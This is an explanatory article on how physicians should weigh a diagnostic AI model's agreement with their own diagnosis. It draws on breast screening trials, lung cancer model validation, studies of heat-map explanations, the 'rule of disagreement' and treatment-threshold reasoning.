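Chan adds a fourth difference in response to the lithium example. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows that he has unstable moods, and she knows what sort of people took part in the trials and how many of them improved. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, she doesn't know which facts about the patient the recommendation depended on.

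For diagnostic models, this seems to compare the wrong things. The classifier corresponds to lithium, and the decision to use the classifier corresponds to the decision to prescribe. If researchers have tested the classifier on emergency patients with shadows on their lungs, the physician can know whom they tested and how often it was right. She doesn't know why it returned "pneumonia" for this patient, just as the psychiatrist doesn't know why lithium helps one patient and not another. Both have to apply an average from a group to one person.

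Chan has a stronger case against models that recommend a drug nobody has tried for the patient's disease. The physician would have no trial of that treatment to consult, and the model's average success with other recommendations would be weak evidence for this one.

### A lung cancer model that did worse in Chicago

The first two differences appear in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a September 2026 study from the European project I3LUNG. The researchers built models to predict how people with advanced lung cancer would fare on immunotherapy. They trained the main models on 1,550 patients from five hospitals in Europe and Israel, then tested them on 274 other patients from the same hospitals and on 251 patients in Chicago.

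Accuracy here is the area under the curve, the same measure as the AUROC in the sepsis studies. For two-year survival, it fell from 0.74 in the test set to 0.60 in Chicago. If a patient who lived for at least two years were randomly paired with one who didn't, the model would give the survivor the better score in about 74 of 100 pairs from the test set and about 60 of 100 from Chicago.

The researchers compared two kinds of model that used the same nine facts about each patient, such as smoking, the sites to which the cancer had spread and two blood values. One kind was a conventional machine-learning model and the other was a neural network:

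| Area under the curve | Conventional, test set | Conventional, Chicago | Neural network, test set | Neural network, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at two years | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Alive at six months | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cancer stable or shrinking | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The Chicago results are uncertain. The margin of error for 0.60 runs from 0.52 to 0.68, and for 0.55 it includes 0.5, so the conventional model may have been no better than chance there at predicting whether treatment would control the cancer. The two kinds of model did about equally well in the test set, as Rudin would expect for this kind of data.

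The patients in Chicago differed from the others in many ways. Their median survival was 22 months, compared with 12.5 months in the test set. One difference, in how oncologists graded patients' fitness on a standard scale, suggests a specific cause. This grade was one of the conventional model's most influential inputs. In the test set, 33 percent of patients had the best grade and 42 percent the second best, compared with 2 percent and 79 percent in Chicago. The researchers note that the grade depends on the clinician and perhaps on the hospital. If oncologists in Chicago give nearly everyone the same grade, it is of little use for telling their patients apart.

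Someone who knew how much the model depended on this grade could have predicted that it would lose accuracy in Chicago, which is a good argument for models that people can read. But the test there showed that both models lost accuracy, and the conventional model lost more than the neural network even though it was easier to read. A physician who hears that a model is "validated" should therefore ask where and when it was tested, and which version was used.

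During development, adding scans and tissue images to the nine facts raised the area under the curve for two-year survival from 0.68 to 0.88 in one group of patients. Such gains did not consistently reappear when the researchers tested the project's more complicated models on new patients from the same hospitals. Nobody has yet measured whether any of these models helps patients live longer. The researchers plan a "silent" study, in which the model will run on about 2,000 patients without affecting their care, followed by a randomised trial.

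### Whether an explanation exposes a false match

An explanation would be valuable if it warned the emergency physician when she and the classifier had both mistaken a clot for pneumonia. A heat map probably won't do this, because it would be red over the shadow in the lower right lung whether the shadow came from pneumonia or a clot. She would take the red area as a sign that the model had detected the pneumonia she sees there.

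A map offered as an explanation of the AI's output marks an area without indicating what about that area mattered. The physician has to supply the reason herself, and she is likely to supply the one she expects. Holm calls this the interpretability gap, and Grote writes that such maps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". If the map looks the same whether the patient has pneumonia or a clot, its likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and it should not make the physician any surer which one the patient has.

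A heat map can expose a different kind of false match. If the classifier had responded to the letter "R" at the edge of the film, the map might be red there, and the physician would have good reason to ignore the output. But if the classifier and the physician both misread the same shadow, the map will look sensible. Maps are therefore better at revealing that a model has used an irrelevant feature than that it has misread a relevant one.

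Even this depends on whether the map describes the model correctly. Grote reports a 2018 experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from a trained network with those from an untrained one with random weights. They also compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels, which could not have learned anything useful about the images. The maps often stayed much the same. A map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything useful can't be good evidence of what it has learned. Other researchers later found the same problem with medical models.

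Holm thinks that better methods could narrow the gap, for instance by adding a sentence that names the feature in the marked area. He also argues that a simplified explanation can be a genuine one. The ideal gas law leaves out much about real gases but still helps people understand them. However, physicists have checked where that law holds and where it fails. An explanation method would need similar checks, so those who favour explanations also need validation.

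When the model's output matches the physician's expectation, a written explanation such as "wedge-shaped shadow at the edge of the lung" would help her more than a red patch on the image. It might remind her that clots produce such shadows. If the explanation named exactly the feature that made her think of pneumonia, she should give the match less weight, because both conclusions would rest on the same evidence. But in practice she may well trust the model more because its explanation matches her own reasoning.

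Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining an output from justifying it. The physician learns from an explanation why the model returned "pneumonia", but before she sends the patient home she needs a justification, which is a reason to think that he has pneumonia.

### Experiments with explanations

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a bad model. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some outputs came from a normal model. Others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. With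 it, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Output only | Output and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when shown the biased outputs, and even that could be due to chance. If the maps had exposed the bias, the clinicians would have ignored those outputs and stayed near 73 percent accuracy. These averages combine cases in which the output matched a clinician's wrong diagnosis with cases in which it led the clinician to abandon a correct one, so they don't show how well the maps worked for false matches alone.

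The melanoma experiment also compared a classifier's output with and without explanations. The explanations made clinicians more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the classifier, but didn't significantly improve accuracy. Even with an explanation, physicians kept most of the wrong diagnoses they shared with the classifier.

The I3LUNG researchers ran a newer experiment with 20 oncologists, half of them lung cancer specialists. Each assessed ten real patients, first alone and then with the conventional model's prediction and charts of how much each fact had raised or lowered it. They had to predict whether the cancer would at least stop growing on treatment, which it did in 65 of the 100 patients. Every patient had one specialist and one non-specialist, making 200 assessments. The published rates imply roughly these numbers of correct predictions:

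| | Without the model | With the model and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer stable or shrinking (130 assessments) | 94 | 113 |
| Cancer growing (70 assessments) | 20 | 17 |
| All (200 assessments) | 114 (57%) | 130 (65%) |

The oncologists improved, but mainly because they became more optimistic. Predicting success for every patient would also have been right 65 percent of the time. When the oncologists estimated survival by choosing one of five time ranges, their accuracy rose from 16.5 to 22.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for choosing at random.

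Even with explanatory charts, participants in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* had trouble distinguishing good advice from bad. They adopted 74.5 percent of the model's correct suggestions, but the specialists also followed 72.2 percent of its incorrect ones, and the non-specialists 63.6 percent. Nobody received the prediction without the charts, so the experiment can't show whether the charts improved or worsened their judgment.

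The oncologists also agreed with each other more when they used the model. The specialist and the non-specialist who assessed the same patient gave the same prediction for about 64 of the 100 patients without the model and about 85 with it. These figures are estimates from the published agreement scores and assume that both groups were equally optimistic. Of the 85 shared predictions, about 57 were right and 28 were wrong. An oncologist who used the model was right 65 percent of the time, which rose only to about 68 percent when a colleague who had also used it agreed with her.

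## Screening programmes in which agreement with the model closes the case

Breast screening programmes closed cases when two readers agreed long before they used AI. If both readers find nothing suspicious on a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), she gets a normal result and nobody looks at the images again until her next screening. Programmes in several countries have now added an AI model to this procedure, in studies covering hundreds of thousands of women. Some of these studies follow the women for years, so researchers can count how often the reader and the model were both wrong.

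### Double reading and arbitration

The British breast screening programme invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. Two trained readers, often radiologists, each decide whether the woman should come back for more tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes how two London centres handle these decisions. At both centres, two "normal" opinions close the case, and a disagreement sends it to arbitration, in which readers look again and make the final decision. One centre also arbitrates cases that both readers want to recall.

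Agreement on "normal" warrants more concern than agreement on "suspicious" because nobody tests a woman whom both readers have passed. A recalled woman has an ultrasound, more images or a biopsy, so a shared false alarm usually comes to light soon.

The two human opinions are often not fully independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined five British screening services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. A model that receives only the images can't be influenced by that decision, though a misleading image may still lead the model and the first reader to the same mistake.

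### Where programmes put the model

Programmes have tried three main designs, and a match closes the case at a different point in each:

| Design | What the model does | When a match on "normal" closes the case |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Reads the images instead of the second human | The first reader and the model both pass the images |
| Triage | Sorts women into single or double reading | The model gives a low risk score and the only human reader finds nothing |
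| Late check | Flags images that humans have already passed | The humans pass the images and the model raises no alarm |

In a cautious version of replacement, the model's output replaces the second reading only when both it and the first reader's opinion are "normal", and a second human reads every other case. This is nearly the same as accepting an output when it matches one's own opinion. With triage, the human reader may already know the model's score, so some matches may occur because the reader deferred to it. The late check is the safest of the three for women with cancer, because the model's output can reopen a case but can't close one that a human wanted to pursue.

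Whether the model and the physician agree also depends on a threshold. The model gives each set of images a score, and the programme decides how high the score must be to count as suspicious. If the threshold is low, the model passes fewer women and sends more to arbitration.

A threshold can also go out of date. Kelly and colleagues set theirs using images from about 2016, then ran the model silently at two services in the winter of 2023–24. In the first two weeks it flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of the women, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human readers, so they had to raise the threshold. They could spot the problem quickly because flags are easy to count. The count would look normal if a model kept flagging the usual number of women but began to flag the wrong ones.

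### What the studies found on the day

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, published in 2023, tested whether a model could replace one of two radiologists in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists and the model read every woman's images, and the researchers compared how many cancers different pairs of readers would have found. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a radiologist paired with the model detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250.

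A later analysis divided the flagged women by who had flagged them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the percentages in the two middle columns, and the last column multiplies them:

| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Model only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
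| Both radiologists, not the model | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Model and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* lists 629 and 632 women in the groups in the third and fourth rows. That works out to about 9 cancers among women flagged by two radiologists but not the model, and about 61 among women flagged by the model and only one radiologist. Agreement from the model was therefore a much stronger sign of cancer than agreement from a second radiologist, but the radiologists recalled more of the women whom two colleagues had flagged.

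The figure for women flagged only by the model is a minimum, because the radiologists sent more than 95 percent of them home without further tests, and some of those sent home may have had cancer.

In Germany's PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each woman's images as usual, but each could choose to use software that showed the model's assessment. If a radiologist using the software judged images normal that the model had classified as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

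For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the others, and recalled a similar proportion of women in both groups. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the software mainly for images that the model had already tagged as normal.

The alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody could tell on the day whether those rejections were correct.

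The software also tagged more than half of examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag before they opened the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Clear images take less time to read anyway, but a radiologist who has seen the tag is not giving a fully independent opinion. The radiologists still found 20 cancers among the women in the AI group whose examinations the software had tagged as normal.

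Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no human had read the tagged images, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, instead of 17.6 percent higher. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged images and can't account for those that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

A Scottish evaluation called GEMINI hid the model's output from the readers during routine screening. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), de Vries, Lip and colleagues report on 10,889 women whom NHS Grampian screened in 2023. After the human readers had decided against recall, senior readers reviewed any images the model had flagged. They reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine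 screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration. In the other seven, two human readers had apparently agreed, wrongly, that the images were normal.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated the cautious version of replacement. At one of the thresholds they tried, it would have reduced the reading workload by 37 percent and still found all 106 cancers. But the 106 didn't include any cancer that both readers and the model had missed, so the simulation couldn't count such a cancer as a failure of the rule.

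### Cancers that both readers pass

When a reader and a model both miss a cancer, the woman has no biopsy and the programme records her as healthy. The detection rate, recall rate and workload don't show how many cancers were missed this way. The error is discovered only when the cancer is found later, either between screenings (an interval cancer), for example after she finds a lump, or at the next screening.

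Warren and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up on 45,602 women, so they knew who had later developed cancer. They took the first reader's original decisions and paired them either with the original second reader or with a model made by Google (which also employs many of the study's authors). Twenty-two readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases as they would in the clinic. The published percentages imply these numbers for the 136 interval cancers:

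| Interval cancers | Two human readers | First reader and model |
|---|---|---|
| Both said "normal", so the case closed | 115 | 92 |
| At least one flagged it, but no recall followed | 13 | 32 |
| Recalled | 8 | 12 |

The top row counts false confirmations, and there were a fifth fewer with the model than with a second human. But the women gained little from this, because arbitrators overruled most of the additional flags. The final decisions caught only 12 interval cancers with the model, compared with 8 with a second human. A rule about agreement therefore can't help much if arbitrators resolve the disagreements wrongly.

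The arbitrators had a hard job, since 8,148 of their 8,732 cases were women without cancer. They overruled the model on 93 women who had or later developed cancer. The researchers knew the cancer's exact location in 84 of these women, and in 36 of the 84 the model had marked the wrong place, so some of its correct flags were lucky. The true number of cancers that both reader and model failed to see is therefore probably higher than 92.

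Among the roughly 40,000 women whom both the first reader and the model had cleared, about 6 in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at that screening, between screenings or at the next one. The rate was about 8 in 1,000 when two human readers had both cleared the woman, and about 16 in 1,000 among all women in the study. More than 99 percent of the matches between the first reader and the model were right, largely because few women have breast cancer.

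A fairer comparison would also allow for how the researchers found these cancers. An interval cancer is one that the original human readers failed to recall, so the model could hardly do worse than they had on these women. It could hardly do better than they had on the 352 cancers found at the original screening, because at least one human reader had flagged each of them. The first reader and the model together cleared 3 of those. In the larger study by Kelly and colleagues, which also used Google's model, the model and the first reader together would have flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had cleared, and cleared 40 that the two had flagged.

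Models also vary in how many interval cancers they flag. Google's model flagged 25 percent across the five services. In another British study, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a model flagged 41.2 percent. A model with a lower threshold will flag more interval cancers and more healthy women, so these figures don't show which model is better.

Not every interval cancer was visible at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found signs of cancer in 37 and nothing in the other 82, even though they knew cancer had followed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers judged 19 of 46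 three-dimensional mammograms to have been truly negative. When a reader and a model agree on "normal" and the images really show nothing, a third reader wouldn't help. Programmes should therefore compare interval cancer rates between ways of reading instead of counting every interval cancer as a mistake.

### The randomised evidence

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which a model decided whether one or two radiologists would read the images. The model also marked suspicious areas for them. Results published in 2023 showed that this triage procedure reduced the reading workload by 44 percent, but they couldn't show how many cancers it had missed.

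*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported on a trial of 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93). The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent.

The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12 percent reduction in the rate. The margin of error runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the result did not show that AI lowers the rate.

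Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. The total in each group is the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that radiologists found roughly 75 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate is a better test of the rule because finding harmless cancers doesn't improve it.

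Even this trial doesn't isolate the effect of accepting a match, because the rate of 1.55 is an average over everyone in the AI group, including the women whose images two radiologists read. Judging the rule would require data on interval cancers among women who had a low score and a single reader. Sweden also screens most women every 18 months to two years, whereas Britain screens every three years, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow.

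A larger British trial, EDITH, should give a more precise answer. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes a plan to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres from May 2026. The trial will randomly assign each clinic day at a centre to use two human readers, a model as second reader, or a model for triage. In both AI groups, a case goes to arbitration if there is disagreement about recall or if the model gives a very high score, even if the humans see nothing.

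If interval cancers are as common as in the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, each group will have about 640. That would narrow the margin of error to roughly 11 percent either way, or a little more because the trial randomises whole clinic days. But the main analysis will come before researchers have counted the interval cancers, which takes more than three years of follow-up. Health officials may therefore have to decide about a national rollout before they know how often the reader and the model were both wrong.

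The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells the women taking part that the AI is as accurate as a human expert. That doesn't show how often the AI and the expert miss the same cancers.

### What ordinary diagnosis lacks

Researchers can test the rule in breast screening because the only question is whether to call a woman back. Nearly every woman has the same four images taken, and the models reject most of the exceptions. In the study by Warren and colleagues, Google's model excluded 8.7 percent of the women, such as those with breast implants, and humans would still have to read these women's images twice. When the model replaces the second reader, the first reader can judge the images without seeing the model's output. Programmes and cancer registries then record who develops cancer, so researchers can trace each case back to the screening where reader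 and model agreed.

The emergency physician has to choose between many possible diagnoses. She has examined her patient and knows his history, while the classifier uses only his chest film. She may have seen its output before she made up her mind. If her diagnosis and the classifier's output are both pneumonia, and he gets better at home on antibiotics, he may have had pneumonia or something that went away by itself. If he had a clot instead and gets worse, he may go to another hospital, and no registry will connect the clot with the original film.

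Without such follow-up, researchers may treat the physician's own conclusion as the truth. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) studied chest X-rays of 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital where radiologists saw a model's findings while writing their reports. On average, the report and the model disagreed on a given finding in 6.5 percent of cases. The researchers measured the model's accuracy against the final reports, so every match counted as correct and the results could not show cases where the model and the radiologist were both wrong.

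They then proposed software that would predict when the radiologist would agree with the model. If the model detected something and the software predicted that she would agree, the finding would go into the report automatically unless she removed it. This could save time, and their plan also includes a second opinion on some serious disagreements. But the software would also predict agreement on mistakes that the model and the radiologist both tend to make.

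Screening also gives women another chance to have a cancer found. In the five British services, the next screening, about three years later, found 789 of the 2,001 cancers. The emergency physician's patient has no next appointment, and a clot that she and the classifier have missed could kill him within days.

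## Rules and safeguards for acting on a matching output

Breast screening programmes can find out years later which matching outputs were wrong. An emergency physician who suspects pneumonia and gets the same answer from the model has to decide during her shift whether to accept it, and she may never learn whether she was right. One proposed rule for her situation is to ask a colleague only when the model disagrees with her.

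### Whether agreement settles the matter

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) describes a "rule of disagreement", which requires the physician in charge to get another physician's opinion if a diagnostic system contradicts her diagnosis. If the system confirms her diagnosis, "no further steps need to be taken".

Kempt and Nagel start from disagreements between two physicians. Each can give reasons, and one may persuade the other, or they may find that they need more evidence. A model can't take part in that discussion, so a physician who disagrees with it can neither settle the conflict nor responsibly dismiss the output. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with her and then dies before they can discuss the case. She shouldn't simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it. When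 the physician and the model agree, there is no conflict to settle, and Kempt and Nagel let her treat the output as confirming evidence.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and they can find this out only by comparing their reasons. A physician can't make that comparison with an opaque model, whether or not it agrees with her. Jongsma and Sand are less worried about relatively simple visual tasks, such as recognising skin cancer, where the link between what the model measures and the disease is fairly certain.

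Jongsma and Sand argue that if a conflict between physician and model requires another physician, a match must require one too. The model would then save no time, which they consider a strong reason to reject the rule of disagreement. They would rather make models easier to interpret and train physicians to supervise them. Rosenbacke and colleagues present them as wanting a further human opinion in every case, but in their own text this requirement is closer to an objection to the rule.

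Asking a colleague about every match might also achieve little. If there are only two possible answers and the majority decides, a colleague who disagrees will be outvoted by the physician and the AI. Her dissent would help the patient only if it led to further action, such as a CT scan. If she looked at the same film, she might also make the same mistake.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call the rule of disagreement "clinically hazardous" because it lets through the errors that are hardest to detect, but they think consulting a colleague every time is impractical. They want the physician to decide whether to consult one, after a match as well as after a conflict, based on how uncertain she is, how much is at stake and whether the patient has asked for another opinion.

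### What "between 5% and 30%" refers to

Rosenbacke and his co-authors estimate that physician and model are both wrong in 5 to 30 percent of all cases, a range they calculated by multiplying the two error rates. This is how the full text of their paper, reprinted in Rosenbacke's thesis, explains the figure. According to the abstract, however, false confirmations decrease diagnostic accuracy "to between 5% and 30%", which would mean that physicians who used AI were wrong at least 70 percent of the time. The estimate itself also assumes high error rates. If physician and model are each right 80 percent of the time, both are wrong in only 4 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2), which is below the range. Both are wrong in 30 percent of cases if, for example, one is right only 50 percent of the time and the other only 40 percent (0.5 × 0.6).

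The model did not cause these errors either, since the physician was already wrong before she saw its output. The estimate is probably too low in one respect, because multiplying the error rates assumes that the errors are independent. Using the same method, Rosenbacke and two co-authors estimated that 6.6 percent of readings in the melanoma experiment were false confirmations. Wies and colleagues later published counts that give 150 of 1,508, or 9.9 percent.

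Rosenbacke and his co-authors concede that the rule of disagreement seems adequate when the model is right more than 95 percent of the time. Shared errors don't change this much, since the physician and the model can then both be wrong in fewer than 5 percent of cases. But those errors can still make up a large share of the matching diagnoses of a rare disease.

### A test of the rule of disagreement

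Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure much like Kempt and Nagel's. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions to compare this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Four datasets were medical (two on skin lesions and two on colonoscopy), and the others covered tasks such as spotting deepfakes.

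The procedure did better than AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But the result depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

| Change in accuracy with the tie-break procedure, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people who saw the AI's advice | +10.4 | −11.9 |
| Compared with people on their own | +15.9 | −17.2 |

The AI was right 77 percent of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. The losses occur because, when the AI is wrong, the procedure gives the right answer only if both people do. If the first person makes the same error as the AI, their answers match and the procedure ends with the wrong answer. If only the second person makes that error, the tie is broken in the AI's favor.

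Berger and colleagues also compared tie-breakers with people who already had their own answer when they saw the AI's advice. When the AI was right, tie-breakers sided with it in 71 percent of conflicts, while the others adopted its answer in only 34 percent. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer in 47 percent of conflicts, compared with 80 percent for the others.

The procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task, and worked best when that person was highly skilled. The weakest third of participants did 17 points better with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice, so a hospital might assign tie-breaking to its senior physicians. However, nobody in the study broke a tie, because Berger and colleagues combined judgements that people had made alone. Real arbitrators may behave differently, as they did in the British screening study when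 they overruled most of the model's additional flags.

The rule of disagreement can therefore improve accuracy on average and still fail the patients whose disease both the physician and the model miss. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those patients, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### The treatment threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a rule in 1975 that takes the consequences into account, and in 1980 they extended it to further tests. Suppose a treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does harm H to one who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, the expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H. Treating is better than not treating when

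> p > H / (H + B)

The physician should treat once the probability is above 20 percent if the benefit is four times the harm, but wait until it is above 80 percent if the harm is four times the benefit.

A test adds a third option and a second threshold. The physician should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is very low, and she should treat without testing when it is very high. Between the two thresholds, testing is worthwhile because the result could change what she does.

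For the emergency physician, the upper threshold matters most. Suppose, as before, that a CT scan always gives the correct diagnosis, but that sending a patient home with a wrong diagnosis now does as much harm as five scans. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the expected harm of skipping the scan is 5(1 − p) times the harm of a scan. Skipping the scan is therefore less harmful than doing it only if p is above 80 percent.

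She is 60 percent sure of pneumonia, so her odds are 1.5 to 1. If a match has a likelihood ratio of 4, it raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 percent, and she should treat. If shared errors cut the ratio to 2, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and she should order the scan:

| Likelihood ratio of the match | Probability of pneumonia | Expected harm of skipping the scan, in scans | Better decision |
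|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 0.7 | Treat |
| 2.9 (as in the melanoma experiment) | 81% | 0.9 | Treat |
| 2 | 75% | 1.25 | Scan |
| 1 (a pure echo) | 60% | 2 | Scan |

The match must have a ratio of at least 2.7 to take her past the threshold. If she assumes the ratio is 4 when it is really 2, she will expect to send home 14 of every 100 such patients with the wrong diagnosis but will send home 25.

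If a mistake did as much harm as 20 scans, the threshold for treating without a scan would be 95 percent. A match from a classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, whose errors were independent of the physician's, would raise her confidence from 60 to only 93 percent, so she should still order the scan. If she had started at 85 percent and the threshold were 80 percent, she could have treated without consulting the model.

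The threshold rule also helps with the dispute about second opinions. Kempt and Nagel's rule is safe if a match always takes the physician past her threshold, and checking every match makes sense only if a match never does. The calculation uses two of the considerations that Rosenbacke and colleagues list. The physician's uncertainty determines her starting probability, and the stakes determine her threshold. The calculation also needs the likelihood ratio of a match, which hospitals rarely know. Several safeguards are meant to keep that ratio high or to measure it.

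### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the output

A match means less if the physician saw the output before she made up her mind. In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians might consult the system first and then "reverse-engineer" a diagnosis to fit its output. To prevent this, they suggest appealing to physicians' professional ethics and using software that only reacts to the physician.

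In the earlier example, a physician and a language model were each right about 800 of 1,000 patients. When they judged separately, they matched on 680 patients, and 94 percent of those matches were right. If she instead sees the output first and adopts it in half of the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, they match on 840 patients, but only 86 percent of those matches are right. The matches reassure her more often but are weaker evidence that she is right, and she loses half of the disagreements that could have warned her.

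Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's output together with the image. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise the diagnosis.

Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed, and they found it less useful. They took no longer to read the images, which removes one common objection to this safeguard. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it reduced their accuracy. However, the group that saw the output immediately was only marginally more accurate, because it also followed the AI's mistakes.

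Radiologists who had assessed a case before seeing the AI's output were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This complicates Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, which needs both an independent first diagnosis and a willingness to consult someone after a conflict. A hospital that introduces independent first diagnoses may therefore have to make consultation after a conflict compulsory.

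The experiment was small, and Fogliato and colleagues chose images on which radiologists tend to disagree. The reference standard was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the same images, so an error that most of them shared with the AI would have counted as correct.

Later work confirms that people who decide first tend to keep their answer. In the data Berger and colleagues analysed, this tendency made them resist wrong advice but also reject most of the correct advice. Deciding first doesn't seem to make physicians more critical of a match. The physicians in Rosenbacke's ear-infection study all decided first and still accepted nearly every false confirmation. One of them explained, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning." Rosenbacke and his co-authors conclude that deciding first had no effect on these errors, but they couldn't measure the effect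 without a group that saw the output first.

They recommend the practice anyway, with good reason. It prevents matches caused by the physician deferring to the model, and it leaves a record the hospital can later use to estimate how informative matches are.

### Withholding uncertain outputs

Developers can also program a model to give no output when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). They used the same kind of cases as in the earlier heat-map experiment but also asked the clinicians to choose treatments.

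The model made 135 predictions, one for each of three diseases in each of 45 patients. Jabbour and colleagues picked out 28 that were mostly wrong. Some clinicians saw these predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place. For those 28 diagnoses, the clinicians' accuracy was:

| | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 56–75% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 56% | 46–66% |
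| Wrong predictions withheld | 64% | 54–73% |

Withholding the predictions removed most of the harm but changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. Clinicians who knew a prediction had been withheld missed 18 percent more diagnoses and 35 percent more treatments than clinicians who had no AI, but gave fewer unnecessary ones. Perhaps some of them took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing much was wrong. A hospital can't assume that physicians who know a prediction was withheld will behave as if there were no model.

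The results also reflect the best case for withholding, because the researchers already knew which predictions were wrong. A real system has to estimate this, usually from the model's own uncertainty, so it is least likely to catch the most convincing false confirmations. Withholding works for a blurred film that scores 0.55, but not for a clot that looks exactly like pneumonia. The classifier may give that film 0.91, and the physician is likely to be confident as well.

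### Warnings about error

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggested a pop-up message to remind physicians that the AI may be wrong even when it agrees with them. They knew of no study that had tested one, but argued that it could hardly do harm.

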